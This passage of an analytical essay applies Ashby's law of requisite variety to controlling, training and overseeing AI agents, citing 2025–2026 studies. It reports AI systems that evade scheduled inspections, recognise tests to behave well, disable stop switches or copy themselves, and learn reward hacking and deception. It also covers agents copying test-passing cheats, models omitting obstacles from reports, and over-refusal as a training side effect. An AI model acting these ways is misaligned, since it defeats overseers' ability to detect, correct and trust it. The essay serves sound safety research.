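In this framework, people can lose control even if no AI gains it and no AI is superintelligent. The payments company Klarna slowed its hiring and used an AI assistant that handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month. Service then deteriorated, particularly in unusual cases, and Klarna began recruiting people again. AI can also add disturbances. Fake evidence takes little effort to produce but a lot of effort for a court to check, and an office that can easily answer one request for information may miss its legal deadline if a thousand arrive together.

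Chin and colleagues also reject certainty as a standard. They compare control to the way a shepherd moves a flock with a dog's help, without directing each sheep.

### A thousand harmful behaviours and one stop button

A set of responses is sufficient if it contains at least one acceptable response to every disturbance, and requisite variety is the size of the smallest such set. Suppose that an AI system could misbehave in 1,000 different ways and that its overseers have only one response, "stop". If any halted state is acceptable, "stop" is an acceptable response to all 1,000 behaviours, so the overseers need only one response rather than 1,000.

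Ashby's bound gives the same answer once it includes buffering. All 1,000 behaviours lead to the outcome "halted" in the "stop" column, so k is 1,000 and the minimum number of outcomes is 1,000 ÷ (1 × 1,000) = 1. The minimum would still be 1 with a million harmful behaviours.

A larger number of internal states would not by itself make a system impossible to control. In *Transcomputability, (Glanville’s corollary of) Ashby’s law of requisite variety and epistemic processes*, Fischer reviews the reasoning of the cyberneticist Ranulph Glanville, who claimed that strict control of even modest systems exceeds the computing limits of the planet. A panel of 400 lamps, each on or off, has about 10¹²⁰ states. Choosing the right response to each state separately would be hopeless, but anyone who only wants the panel dark can turn off the main switch.

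The overseers also have to let the AI run when it is behaving well, so they need a signal for when to stop it. If failures are rare, this signal carries very little information, like the reports on the thermostat's corrections. It can still be very hard to obtain, and the law does not account for the work required. For example, an expert might need a week to determine whether a change to a program conceals a security flaw, even though the answer is just yes or no.

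An imperfect signal also causes unnecessary stops. Suppose a detector catches 99% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 100 out of 100,000 actions are harmful, the detector catches 99 of them. It also flags 999 harmless actions, so about ten out of eleven stops are false alarms.

Stopping an AI is not enough if someone still has to finish its task. For example, if an AI prepares medicines that hospital patients need the same day, stopping it prevents a wrong dose but leaves patients untreated. If the AI can make 1,000 different errors and each needs its own correction, the overseers need 1,000 responses. If pharmacists can correct 900 of the errors by discarding the batch and making it again, the overseers need only 101 responses, one for those 900 errors and one for each of the other 100.

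Stopping a system may also leave it in an unacceptable state. Yampolskiy imagines a passenger telling a self-driving car to stop. Under what he calls explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it drives to a rest stop because it infers that the passenger wants a toilet. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and stops at a gym because it has decided that the passenger needs exercise. To stop safely, the car has to steer, signal and find a gap in the traffic, and the passenger, who says only one word, depends on it for all of these responses.

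### Preventing failures and correcting them

The stop button and the signal for using it do different jobs. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, complain that laws and standards often confuse control with oversight. They use *control* for operational measures that prevent failures, either before or while a system runs, such as limits built into its software. *Oversight* detects failures, puts them right, or gives people an incentive to avoid them. It includes audits, appeals against automated decisions, and liability for harm. (Other writers also use "oversight" for the power to stop an AI.)

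An alarm that detects unusual behaviour is oversight in this sense, and the stop button is control. The alarm prevents nothing if nobody can act on it. Manheim and Homewood therefore conclude that oversight can prevent failures only when some form of control is available.

Oversight after a failure, like error-controlled regulation, responds only once something has gone wrong. It works for a bank that discovers a fraudulent payment in time to reverse it, but not when the first failure is fatal. It also fails if reviewers cannot recognise the mistake. Adding a second reviewer may help if the first was careless, but not if neither understands the problem.

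Engineers can control a car's fuel injection, which works too fast for anyone to supervise, because they know the system well enough to set its limits in advance. When an AI changes complex software, programmers can run tests, but a person watching the changes often cannot tell what they will do. Requiring that person to approve each change may be only a formality. Manheim and Homewood accept that meaningful supervision is sometimes impossible, and want developers to show that their methods are sufficient for each risk.

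### Reducing the number of responses needed

People can often narrow what an AI is allowed to do. A hospital pump with a fixed maximum dose will not exceed it, whatever the software requests, so the overseers need no response to larger requests. New situations make control more difficult. Manheim and Homewood describe a self-driving car whose safety plan relies on a passenger who can take over. The plan stops working if the owner starts using the car to transport children, even though the car has not changed.

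Coarser goals also reduce the number of responses a regulator needs. A company that only wants its AI to keep customer records private has less to regulate than one that wants every email to be well written. But many tasks are worth doing only if somebody gets the details right, as with the hospital's medicines.

The most ambitious reply is to delegate the regulation to an AI that people can trust. Yampolskiy quotes the researchers Everitt and Hutter, who point out that designers choose an AI's goals, and that greater intelligence is no threat if the AI uses it only to help people. He answers that an AI that knows better than people will take control from them, leaving humanity "either protected or respected, but not both". This answer confuses holding a target with choosing one. In the water bath, the dial sets the target temperature and the thermostat only holds it. Yampolskiy's objection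 applies to the car that chooses the gym, because that AI also chooses the target.

He also doubts that safety-minded people will build the first general AI. In 2020 he estimated that a leading AI conference drew over 10,000 people and its safety workshop at most 100. He calculated that even if the safety researchers were ten times as productive as the others, they would have only about a 9% chance of building it. This calculation assumes that a randomly chosen researcher will build the first general AI. Chin and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that three companies accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces, so the practices of a few companies matter much more than conference attendance.

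Speed is a problem for any plan that relies on a person to intervene. If an AI makes 50 changes a second and its overseer takes two seconds to press a stop button, the AI makes 100 more changes before it stops. An automatic switch would be faster, but it can respond only to signs that somebody thought to program it to detect.

The cost of a shutdown can also make a working stop button useless. Suppose a shutdown costs £10,000 and would prevent a harm costing £1 million. Stopping the AI is worthwhile whenever the chance of harm is above 1%. If the company comes to depend on the AI so heavily that a shutdown costs £500,000, stopping it is worthwhile only when the chance is above 50%. The button still works, so the company's intrinsic variety is the same, but its effective variety is smaller because it will no longer act on many warnings that once would have led it to stop the AI.

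### When the system anticipates its overseers

Ashby remarked that when the disturbances come from an opponent, regulation becomes a game. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* (2019) quotes Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, asking whether any creator can "play a significant game with his own creature". Chess programs have settled that question by beating the people who wrote them. They also show that the more complex side does not always win, since a human brain is far more complex than a chess program on a phone.

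An opponent looks for gaps in security. Chin and colleagues describe a guard who passes an entrance every three minutes, which gives an intruder two and a half minutes to force it open. A burglar who has watched the patrol will start just after the guard leaves, while a fire is no more likely to start then than at any other time.

Conant and Ashby's proof that an optimal regulator gains nothing from choosing at random assumes that disturbances have fixed probabilities, so it does not carry over to an opponent that adapts to the regulator. Suppose overseers can inspect one of ten parts of an AI's work each day, and 90% of its accidental errors occur in billing. Inspecting billing every day catches 90% of those errors. But an AI that has the schedule and acts to avoid detection will misbehave in another part, where the overseers will never catch it. If they instead choose a part at random each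 day, they have a 10% chance of catching it wherever it misbehaves.

Random inspection works better against repeated misconduct than against a single act. If each day of misconduct has a 10% chance of being caught, an AI that misbehaves on 20 days has an 88% chance of being caught at least once. But an AI that needs to succeed only once to do irreversible damage has a 90% chance of succeeding on its first attempt.

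Tests are also less informative when models anticipate them. Suppose that half of a company's candidate models are unsafe, and that a test fails 90% of the unsafe models and none of the safe ones. The result provides 0.76 bits of information about whether a model is safe. If the unsafe models recognise the test four times out of five and then behave well, the test fails only 18% of them and provides 0.10 bits. If they recognise it every time, it provides no information. Chin and colleagues report that Meta's 2026 safety policy lists awareness of evaluations and of monitors among the abilities that could enable a loss of control.

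An opponent may be able to change the table of outcomes. "Stop" was enough for 1,000 harmful behaviours because it led to a halted state in every row. If the AI can disable the switch or copy itself to another computer, "stop" no longer works in every row. Everitt and Hutter think control may be nearly impossible when an AI is much more intelligent than people and is trying to escape. This argument is stronger than one from complexity alone, but it depends on the AI's goals and what it can reach. Putting the switch on a separate circuit that the AI cannot operate would prevent the AI from disabling it, but would not stop a copy already running elsewhere.

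## How much training can fix in an AI model, 2025 to 2026

A stop button is for an AI system that has started to misbehave, but developers would rather train the system so that it seldom needs stopping. Training is selection in Ashby's sense because it narrows the many ways a model could behave to the few that people accept. When people make this selection through their judgements, the information in those judgements may limit how much training can fix.

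### Choosing between two answers

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing, a stage known as pretraining. Developers then often train it on human preferences. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. A second model learns to predict such choices and scores new answers, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. (Some methods leave out the second model and train on the choices directly.)

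A rater's choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information about what people want. It carries less if the choice is predictable or the rater makes mistakes. When the two answers are equally likely to be better, a rater who picks the better one three times out of four supplies about 0.19 bits per comparison.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports that Llama 2-Chat, which Meta released in 2023, learned from more than 1.4 million human comparisons. Each comparison carries at most one bit, so 1.4 million of them carry at most 1.4 million bits. A model with seven billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 112 billion bits.

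The comparisons therefore cannot set every number in the model separately, but training doesn't require that. Twenty yes-or-no answers can single out one possibility in a million if each answer halves the possibilities that remain, as in Ashby's search for one atom. Preference data is much less efficient, since thousands of comparisons may all teach the model the same thing, such as that people dislike insults.

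### Feedback as a limited channel

*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) treats a person giving feedback as a channel with two stages. The person first forms a judgement about what they want, then expresses it. The feedback can carry no more information than the stage with the smaller capacity allows. If a programmer knows exactly what is wrong with a program but can only press "good" or "bad", expression is the bottleneck. If someone can write pages of comments but cannot follow the program, the bottleneck is judgement, which Cao considers the more usual case.

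Cao uses this channel to derive a minimum error rate. Suppose a person wants one of M equally likely things, and an answer that suits one of them is wrong for the rest.

1. Any answer the model gives amounts to a guess at which of the M things the person wants.
2. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how often anyone can guess correctly from a given amount of information.
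3. The feedback supplies at most C bits, the capacity of the channel.

The result is

error rate ≥ 1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M

With 1,024 possibilities and a capacity of 4 bits, the model is wrong at least half the time. Getting the error rate down to 10% takes at least 8 bits, or 17 bits if there are about a million possibilities. This lower bound on the error rate is loose when the capacity is very small. For 1 bit and 1,024 possibilities, the bound is 80%, but even the best guesser would be wrong 99.8% of the time.

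The number of labels does not appear in the formula, so Cao concludes that adding labels alone cannot push the error below this floor. This conclusion assumes that each case has its own target, drawn afresh, and that the learner gets one piece of feedback about it. Labels on other cases can help the learner interpret that feedback but cannot supply information missing from it. If all the labels concerned one lasting target, their information would add up, and ten perfect yes-or-no answers would identify it among 1,024 possibilities. Many real wishes do last, such as the wish for correct arithmetic, so labels on different sums all help.

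Even with a lasting target, more labels do not help if the raters all make the same mistake. Suppose 101 raters each judge a program correctly three times out of four. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on fewer than one in a million programs. But if a quarter of programs contain a flaw that none of the raters can see, the majority is wrong about all of those, and so would another thousand raters be. The limit here is a lack of variety, because the raters give the same response to programs that need different ones.

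Cao also gives an upper bound on error, from a family of results called PAC-Bayes. With high probability, the average error on new cases is at most

training error + √((KL + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

Here m is the number of labels, δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and KL measures how far training has moved the model from a starting point chosen without using the labels. More labels normally shrink the second term, but Cao's limit on KL grows by C with each label, plus some smaller terms. If KL reaches that limit, m cancels out and the second term stays at about √(C/2), with C converted from bits to nats (0.69 nats per bit). For a 4-bit channel the term is 1.18, and since an error rate cannot exceed 1, the upper bound then guarantees nothing. A model that depends less on its particular labels gets a better guarantee.

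The two bounds apply to the same error rate only if the training cases come from the artificial mixture of targets that Cao uses for the lower bound. Cao leaves measuring the capacity of real feedback to future work, so nobody can yet use the formula to calculate how often a particular model will go wrong.

Cao suggests that the bottleneck helps explain *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Once a model has learned everything the labels convey about what people want, further training can only fit the raters' quirks, such as a bias toward confident answers. This may well happen, but sycophancy can also arise without a narrow channel. If raters sincerely prefer flattery, the model would learn to flatter even more precisely through a wider channel.

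### When the AI can tell more situations apart

*Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (Nixon, 2026) considers two agents that observe the same events but have different amounts of memory. The agent with more memory can tell more histories apart. In one example, an agent with 16 memory states distinguishes 781 classes of history, while an agent with a single state distinguishes 289. For the second agent to act on the first's intentions, the first has to send enough information to separate the classes that the second merges.

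The proof is a counting argument like Ashby's. If the second agent merges three situations that call for different actions, a one-bit message cannot tell it which of the three it is in. When all classes are equally common, the least rate of communication is

log₂ 781 − log₂ 289 = 1.43 bits per step

Below this rate some of the first agent's intentions are lost, whatever code the two agents use.

Nixon applies the idea to human feedback. Since a comparison carries at most one bit, the number of comparisons has to grow at least linearly with the gap in bits, so a gap of 10 bits requires at least ten comparisons and a gap of 20 bits at least twenty. If an AI distinguishes a thousand times as many situations, the gap grows by only about 10 bits, which raises the minimum by about ten comparisons. The count can also greatly overstate the need. In one of Nixon's tests, an agent with a structured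 policy visited some histories much more often than others, and the required rate fell by a factor of up to 19.

There are two reasons not to read this as a forecast for real training. First, Nixon's experiments use eight simulated environments in which a program can count the classes, but the corresponding numbers are unknown for people and for large language models. Nixon therefore describes applications that do not follow directly from a theorem as qualitative. Second, in Nixon's table of applications the AI sends the message and the person receives it, whereas in preference training the person sends the feedback. The theorem therefore bears more directly on how well an AI can explain itself to people than on how much it can learn from them.

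### A few bits with wide effects

The main reply to both arguments is that pretraining has already done most of the selecting. A model trained on millions of conversations can write like a patient teacher, a con man or a bored clerk. If it has a thousand such patterns available, choosing one takes about 10 bits. Feedback then only has to convey which pattern people want, without spelling out what a patient teacher would say in every situation.

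Chen and colleagues had one AI model, Claude Sonnet 5, design training data for an early version of another, Claude Opus 4.8. The best result, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap between the early version's score and a perfect score in a safety audit. The released model, after Anthropic's full training, closed 72%. However, the early version had already received some training on relevant data, and the audit covered only the ten kinds of failure that the examples were meant to correct.

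The number of examples also understates the information in them. English carries roughly one bit per letter, by an estimate that goes back to Shannon, so 2,400 answers of 600 characters would carry about 1.4 million bits, as many as Llama 2-Chat's comparisons could. The examples that worked best came from simple templates and public datasets, so much of their text would have been predictable. They probably carried much less than 1.4 million bits, but still more than one bit each.

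If a little training can select a broad pattern of conduct, that pattern may be a harmful one. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models on examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. The models then gave harmful and deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. This spread from narrow training to general misconduct is called *emergent misalignment*. It did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class.

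Anthropic found a similar spread from *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Models that learned to cheat on Anthropic's coding tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated tasks. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute, describes this result and reports some of the same effect in a different training setup.

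Anthropic's researchers largely prevented the spread by telling the model, in one line added to its training instructions, that reward hacking was acceptable there. They hypothesized that the model had learned in pretraining that cheats tend to be bad in other ways too, and that the added line broke this association.

A simplified calculation shows how so little text could have such a large effect. Suppose training weighs two patterns, an honest assistant and a malicious one, and starts with the malicious one at 1 in 1,000. If each example of insecure code written without a warning is 30 times as likely to come from a malicious assistant, three examples raise its probability to 96%. If the context makes the same code just as likely from an honest assistant, the code is no longer evidence of malice, and the probability stays at 1 in 1,000. Real training does not literally weigh two patterns,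 but the calculation agrees with both experiments.

*Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), a commentary on Anthropic's work, objects that a fix that has to come from the wording of a prompt is not a fix. The line added to the prompt indeed did not stop the cheating, and using it requires developers to know what kind of misconduct their training might reward. But a shortage of bits explains neither the harm nor the remedy. In both cases a small signal had a large effect, and the difficulty was predicting which signal would.

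### Correcting ten failures in small models

Chen and colleagues' main study tried to correct one failure at a time in open models with two to seven billion parameters. Teams of five AI agents proposed training methods. Each method could use one processor for about 30 minutes, and the agents could not copy answers from a stronger model. Each team tried to improve its model's scores on three to five tests of the same failure, and Chen and colleagues kept another test hidden.

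The table gives the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the best method closed:

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits the grading instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
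| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
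| Sycophancy | Gives in to the user's stated belief | 26% |

The models and tests differ between rows, so the table doesn't show which failures are harder to fix. The figures are geometric means, which fall sharply if one test improves much less than the others. In all ten cases, the top method also did better than the untrained model on the hidden test. The methods the researchers selected for further testing still worked on larger models.

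Open-ended audits, in which another AI tries to draw out the bad behaviour over several turns, gave more mixed results and showed only partial regulation. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is safer, the best method for prompt injection reduced the score from 8.7 to 2.1. The best method for deception closed 82% of the gap on the tests but reduced the audit score only from 7.5 to 5.7.

The tests also determined what the agents fixed. When a team had only one prompt-injection test to improve, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that test. On three other tests it closed 69%, 2% and −12%, the negative figure meaning that it made the model worse. A single test left a lot of behaviour unconstrained, as Ashby's criteria for a good society did.

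Chen and colleagues looked for side effects by testing mathematics, general knowledge and the ability to follow instructions. They rejected a method if the trained model scored so far below the untrained model on any test that the two margins of error did not overlap. This rule catches only large losses, because with 300 general-knowledge questions and scores of about 60%, each margin is about 5.5 points either way, and a model could lose ten points and still pass. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may have harmed abilities they did not measure.

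Over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests, was a more revealing side effect. In a separate experiment on jailbreaks, three teams each tried to improve results on one test, and a check rejected methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. On HarmBench, one of the tests, the rejected methods closed 80% of the gap and the accepted ones 29%. With the worst of the rejected methods, the model answered 6% of harmless requests, while the check required 58%.

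Training that only makes a model more likely to refuse reduces its answers to both harmful and harmless requests. This is Tinbergen's problem of one instrument and two targets, so a method has to teach the model to distinguish the two kinds of request.

The poor results for sycophancy seem to have a different cause. Chen and colleagues repeated that search with restrictions on the methods. When the agents could construct any data but had to use ordinary training on example answers, they closed at most 4.5% of the gap. When they could also train the model to stay close to the answers of an unchanged copy of itself, they closed 18.7%, and with no restriction on the type of training they closed 26.4%. The copy contained no new information about what people want, so the agents already had the data they needed for a better result, but ordinary training could not make good use of it. Each figure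 comes from a single run, so the exact differences are uncertain.

### Adding an instruction

Developers can also correct a model without retraining it, by adding to the instructions it receives with each task. In November 2026 OpenAI released two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. According to the safety report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, they performed about as well as the previous model on most alignment tests but more often failed to mention known obstacles when reporting on their work. For example, a model might not mention that a file it needed was missing. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that added instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

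One instruction can cover thousands of different obstacles because the model can already report them, as the reply about pretraining predicts. But the instruction works only where somebody has included it, and even then some reports are still incomplete. A user who reads a report that mentions no obstacles can't tell whether there were none or the model left them out.

OpenAI also found that both models in the same release had become easier to jailbreak, and it adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. This regression could have come from a correction that changed two behaviours together or from an unrelated change in training, so it is not evidence for a limit of variety.

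### Rejecting a cheat that others can see

Correcting an agent that misbehaved may not protect the agents around it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task properly.

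When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of one another's code, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had labelled "accepted". In one experiment, Vaid replaced the automatic labels with an AI reviewer that read the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Even so, 34% of the agents who then saw the cheats in the record (59 of 172) cheated themselves. In another experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%.

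Every agent had the rule in its instructions, so not knowing the rule doesn't explain the cheating. Vaid offers two explanations: an "accepted" label may act as permission, and the record supplies working code that passes the faulty test. Rejecting a cheat removes the permission but leaves the code visible in the record. Vaid proposes testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread. Deletion would give the reviewer a response that was not available before.

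The choice of model affected the results more than the label did. In all 84 cases where Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test, while most of the other models often copied the cheat. All the models had the same rule and record, so the difference comes from the models and not from the capacity of the correction.

Warnings from honest teammates worked better than rejection if they came early. With no label on the cheat, one warning in the team's chat cut the number of agents who cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. In a different experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. The second warning contained almost no new information, so its effect is hard to explain by the number of bits it carried. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

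Vaid also checked whether the cheating carried over to a new problem with an empty record. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where cheating had spread without any labels, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Seeing a cheat did not retrain the models, and replacing an agent removed most of the effect.

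## Whether reviewers can keep up with AI agents, 2025 to 2026

In Vaid's experiment an AI reviewer read the agents' code, but in many workplaces the reviewer is still a person. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, can ask the user for permission before running a command. The user then regulates the agent with two responses, approve and reject.

### Approving commands one at a time

Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless and users are right to approve them, so this rate does not in itself show carelessness. But at that rate, each answer carries at most 0.19 bits of information on average. Users reject 39% of the plans the tool proposes before starting work, so an answer about a plan can carry up to 0.96 bits on average, about five times as much.

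Many users had also stopped reviewing commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. In June 2026, about 48% of the tool's command-line users had a standing rule that allowed nearly any command.

To find out how much reviewers miss, Anthropic used a research vendor to hire 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an artificial environment and knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran. The 1,053 cases are therefore one decision each by 1,053 people. Anthropic gave the same commands to its *classifier*, an AI filter that allows or blocks each action an agent proposes. The results were:

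| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Together they would have caught 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, instead of six.

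The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This loss of attention through repeated approval is called *approval fatigue*. It explains only some of the misses, since the testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

All 1,053 commands were dangerous, so the experiment measured misses but not false alarms. A filter that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The testers also had none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than a programmer whose files were. Anthropic sells the tool and benefits if customers trust it to work unattended.

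The best figures on false alarms come from an earlier Anthropic post about the classifier, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In a sample of 10,000 actions from the company's own staff, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, though with so few cases the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic concedes in the post that switching to the classifier is arguably a step back for someone who reviews every action carefully.

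Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This agrees with the experiment, but it is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode, possibly to suit the work. Another limitation is that an AI model did the grading.

An outside company, Trajectory Labs, tested whether instructions hidden in web pages and other data could make the agent do something harmful. With the classifier on, none of the attacks succeeded against the three Claude models it tested. But even without the classifier or approvals, only 0.09% of attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded on average, so there were very few successful attacks for the classifier to prevent.

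### Time, information, skill and responses

Approving commands is only one way to oversee an agent. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, report interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers set limits before giving an agent a task, and often planned the work with it. They rarely watched it run, partly because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. Most of the reviewing they described took place after the agent had finished.

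They also took shortcuts. Some checked the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it, while others skimmed its summary or accepted code that passed its tests. When the work was unfamiliar, some simply trusted the agent. Interviews can show that people use these shortcuts, but not how many errors get through because of them.

The interviews suggest that reviewers can be short of time, information, skill or ways to respond, and that fixing one shortage may do nothing for another.

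Reviewers were short of time because agents write so much code, and because a developer who asks for a correction may have to reread everything in case the agent changed something else. If each reading takes half an hour, the first reading and three rounds of corrections take two hours. Smaller tasks, more reviewers and a tool that marks every change since the last reading would all help.

More time doesn't help a reviewer who lacks the right information. One developer estimated that agents are wrong about their own reasons 10% of the time, and just as confident when they are wrong. Studying such an explanation for an hour won't reveal what the agent did, but a log of its actions might. AI reviewers also need the right information. When the safety company Apollo Research tested Anthropic's classifier with artificial attacks, Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information,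 such as whether a code repository was public or private. The classifier's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

Another developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They read every line of the code but could say only that the lines "looked legit". This developer lacked skill in Go, so the remedy is training or a reviewer who knows the language.

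A reviewer who spots a mistake may still be unable to correct it. One developer found that better directions did not help an agent that had gone off course, and that the only solution was to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. The developer also could not choose the model, because another team had set up the agent. Such reviewers need more ways to respond, such as undoing one step. Anthropic's tool adds an automatic response. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the tool goes back to asking the user.

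In Anthropic's experiment, the danger was clear from the text of the request, the testers were professionals, and they could choose "reject". They therefore most likely lacked attention, which can be grouped with time. Longer explanations of each command would probably have made that shortage worse. Giving someone a legal duty to oversee an agent does not give them the information, skill, power to reject, or time to do it.

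### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

The shortages may also grow over time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents damages the abilities it depends on:

1. An agent that seldom fails gives its overseer little to do, so the overseer's attention drifts.
2. Overseers who leave the work to the agent stop practising it and lose the skill to judge it, which is called *deskilling*.
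3. The failures that most need a person are rare and difficult, and the overseer is now poorly prepared for them.
4. If developers use people's approvals to train or evaluate agents, careless approvals reward work that is easy to approve.

The more a system does by itself, the less able its operators are to take over when it fails. Lisanne Bainbridge called this the irony of automation in 1983, writing about industrial plants and aircraft. The first three steps apply the same idea to AI agents.

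The evidence is uneven. Anthropic's figures for long sessions support the first step, at least over a few hours. For deskilling, Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people who relied on AI thought less critically. They also cite a study that found weaker connections between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay with AI is different from supervising an agent. A direct test would measure how well reviewers do a task unaided before and after several months of supervising agents that do it.

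Mitchell and colleagues present the fourth step as a potential feedback loop. Ashby's search for a better society had a similar flaw, since the machine could stop searching because the police had stopped recording assaults. An agent trained on approvals receives the signal "good" whenever a tired person clicks "approve", whether or not the work is good.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned when to trust a search engine. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results for people to judge, whereas an agent acts, and its overseer must follow a many-step plan as the agent carries it out. They add that agents are improving faster than researchers can study their effects on people. This shows that adapting is harder than before, but not that it is impossible. Dhanorkar's developers had already adapted, both by dividing work into pieces small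 enough to check and by skimming.

Another objection is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these help, but point out that people need attention and skill to use them, and that a fluent explanation can increase trust in a wrong answer.

Their own remedies include breaks, rotation between tasks, regular work without AI, and a rule that reviewers must not benefit from approving. These can conflict. A reviewer who spends one day in five working without AI keeps more skill but has a fifth less time to review.

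Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors among the cases a reviewer sees. If a company plants 50 in a month and the reviewer catches 20, it can estimate, without waiting for a real failure, that the reviewer catches about 40% of errors like the planted ones, give or take 14 percentage points. They acknowledge that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers may use the results to judge staff.

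### AI reviewers as amplifiers

People who cannot review everything can have an AI do most of the reviewing and check the AI's work themselves. This is amplification in Ashby's sense, as when the twenty mechanics maintained two thousand air conditioners. Anthropic's classifier works this way for commands whose danger is fairly easy to recognise.

Review is harder when a system is more capable than its reviewer. Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for methods that would let weaker overseers reliably supervise stronger systems. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* gives the example of models that write millions of lines of code too complicated for people to follow.

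Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes with the gap in ability. They had AI models play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent trying to get past it. To compare models, they used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. The expected chance that an overseer with rating E_G beats an opponent with rating E_H is

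1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

so a player rated 400 points below an opponent wins about one game in eleven. Each model had a general rating, based on people's comparisons of its answers, and separate ratings for its skill as overseer and as opponent in each game. Engels and colleagues fitted lines showing how these skills rose with general ability, then estimated how often oversight would succeed when the opponent's general rating was 400 points higher:

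| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a party game | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect hidden behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Prevent an AI's escape in a simulation | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest figure, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time. A verdict that is right 51.7% of the time provides less than a thousandth of a bit of information about which side is right. In the other three games, an overseer playing at random would almost never win.

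The outcome depended on which side gained more from extra ability, as well as on the size of the gap. In the debate game, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters did not win more often. In the code game, extra ability helped the side hiding something more than it helped the overseer. A method of oversight is therefore more promising if extra ability helps the overseer more than the opponent. However, the debate result may be partly misleading because the questions did not get harder. The better judges may simply have known more of the answers, as Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias*.

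The estimates in the table allow for a chain of overseers. A trusted model checks one that is slightly stronger, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and every link has to hold. Suppose that a task favours the overseer by 400 points when both sides have the same general rating, and that each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill to either role. The chance of successfully overseeing a system 400 points stronger is then:

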